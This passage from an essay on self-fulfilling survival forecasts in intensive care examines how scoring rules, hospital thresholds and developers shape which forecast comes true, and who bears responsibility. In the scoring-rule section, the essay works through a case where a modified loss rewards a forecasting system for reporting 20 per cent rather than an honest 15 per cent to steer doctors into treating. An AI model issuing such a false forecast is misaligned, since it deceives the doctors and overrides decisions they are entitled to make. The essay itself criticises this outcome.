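Another remedy is to change how developers score the forecasts. Under squared error, a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability, as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. When it does affect the outcome, squared error also rewards making the outcome easier to predict.

One possible correction is to subtract a point for every survivor. If y is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the loss becomes

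(y − θ)² − y.

The forecast of 0 still scores 0, but the forecast of 0.3 now scores 0.21 − 0.3 = −0.09, which is better. Any forecast p that comes true has an average loss of −p² under this rule, so the self-confirming forecast with the most survivors always has the lowest loss. The rule still encourages honesty if the forecast has no effect on survival, since the extra term is then the same whatever the forecast.

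The rule can reward a lie when the forecast does have an effect. Suppose only 15 of another 100 patients would survive with treatment. An honest forecast of 15 per cent leads to withdrawal and a loss of 0.0225. If the system forecasts 20 per cent instead, the doctors treat the patients and the loss falls to 0.13 − 0.15 = −0.02. The false forecast saves 15 people, but it deceives the doctors and overrides their threshold. If 20 per cent is too high a threshold, the hospital should lower it openly.

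### Judging the system by what happens to patients

van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to pay less attention to predictive accuracy and more to changes in treatment and patients' outcomes. They criticize American and European regulators for guidance that concentrates on monitoring predictive performance. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* makes a related complaint, that clinical researchers usually treat prediction as a goal in itself instead of a means of choosing treatment.

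Outcomes are harder to interpret than accuracy scores. If survival rises after a hospital adopts a system, the cause may be a new drug or a change in who comes to the hospital. A randomized trial addresses this problem, but it doesn't determine which outcomes are good. A system judged only by survival would score best if doctors never withdrew treatment, even from people who would never wake or who had said they would not want to live that way. Elmer and colleagues stress that families can rightly choose withdrawal even when recovery is possible, for example because the patient would not have accepted the likely quality of life.

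### Who chooses the forecast

Accuracy can't justify choosing a forecast of 0 over one of 30 per cent, because each is correct if doctors act on it. Someone has to choose between them for other reasons, and the hospital bears the main responsibility because it decides how doctors use the forecast. Its threshold also determines which forecasts can come true. If the hospital raised the threshold to 35 per cent, doctors would withdraw treatment after a forecast of 30 per cent, making that forecast false. Only a forecast of 0 would then be correct when doctors acted on it.

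The developer is responsible for saying which treatment a forecast assumes and whether the training data include patients who died after withdrawal. A developer who knows that doctors will use a threshold can't excuse a forecast of 0 by pointing out that everyone died. But a developer who has stated the assumption clearly is not to blame if the hospital ignores it.

The doctor and the family remain responsible for the decision about a particular patient, provided they have the information they need. Mertens and colleagues hold that a doctor who acts on the best available evidence and turns out to be wrong has not necessarily done anything morally objectionable. A doctor is at fault, however, for refusing to acknowledge that the decision settled an uncertain outcome, a refusal Hieronymi would call bad faith. So a doctor should not tell a family that the patient has no chance when the forecast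 assumes that treatment will stop. The family needs to know that 30 in 100 such patients survive if treatment continues, and what condition the survivors are likely to be in.
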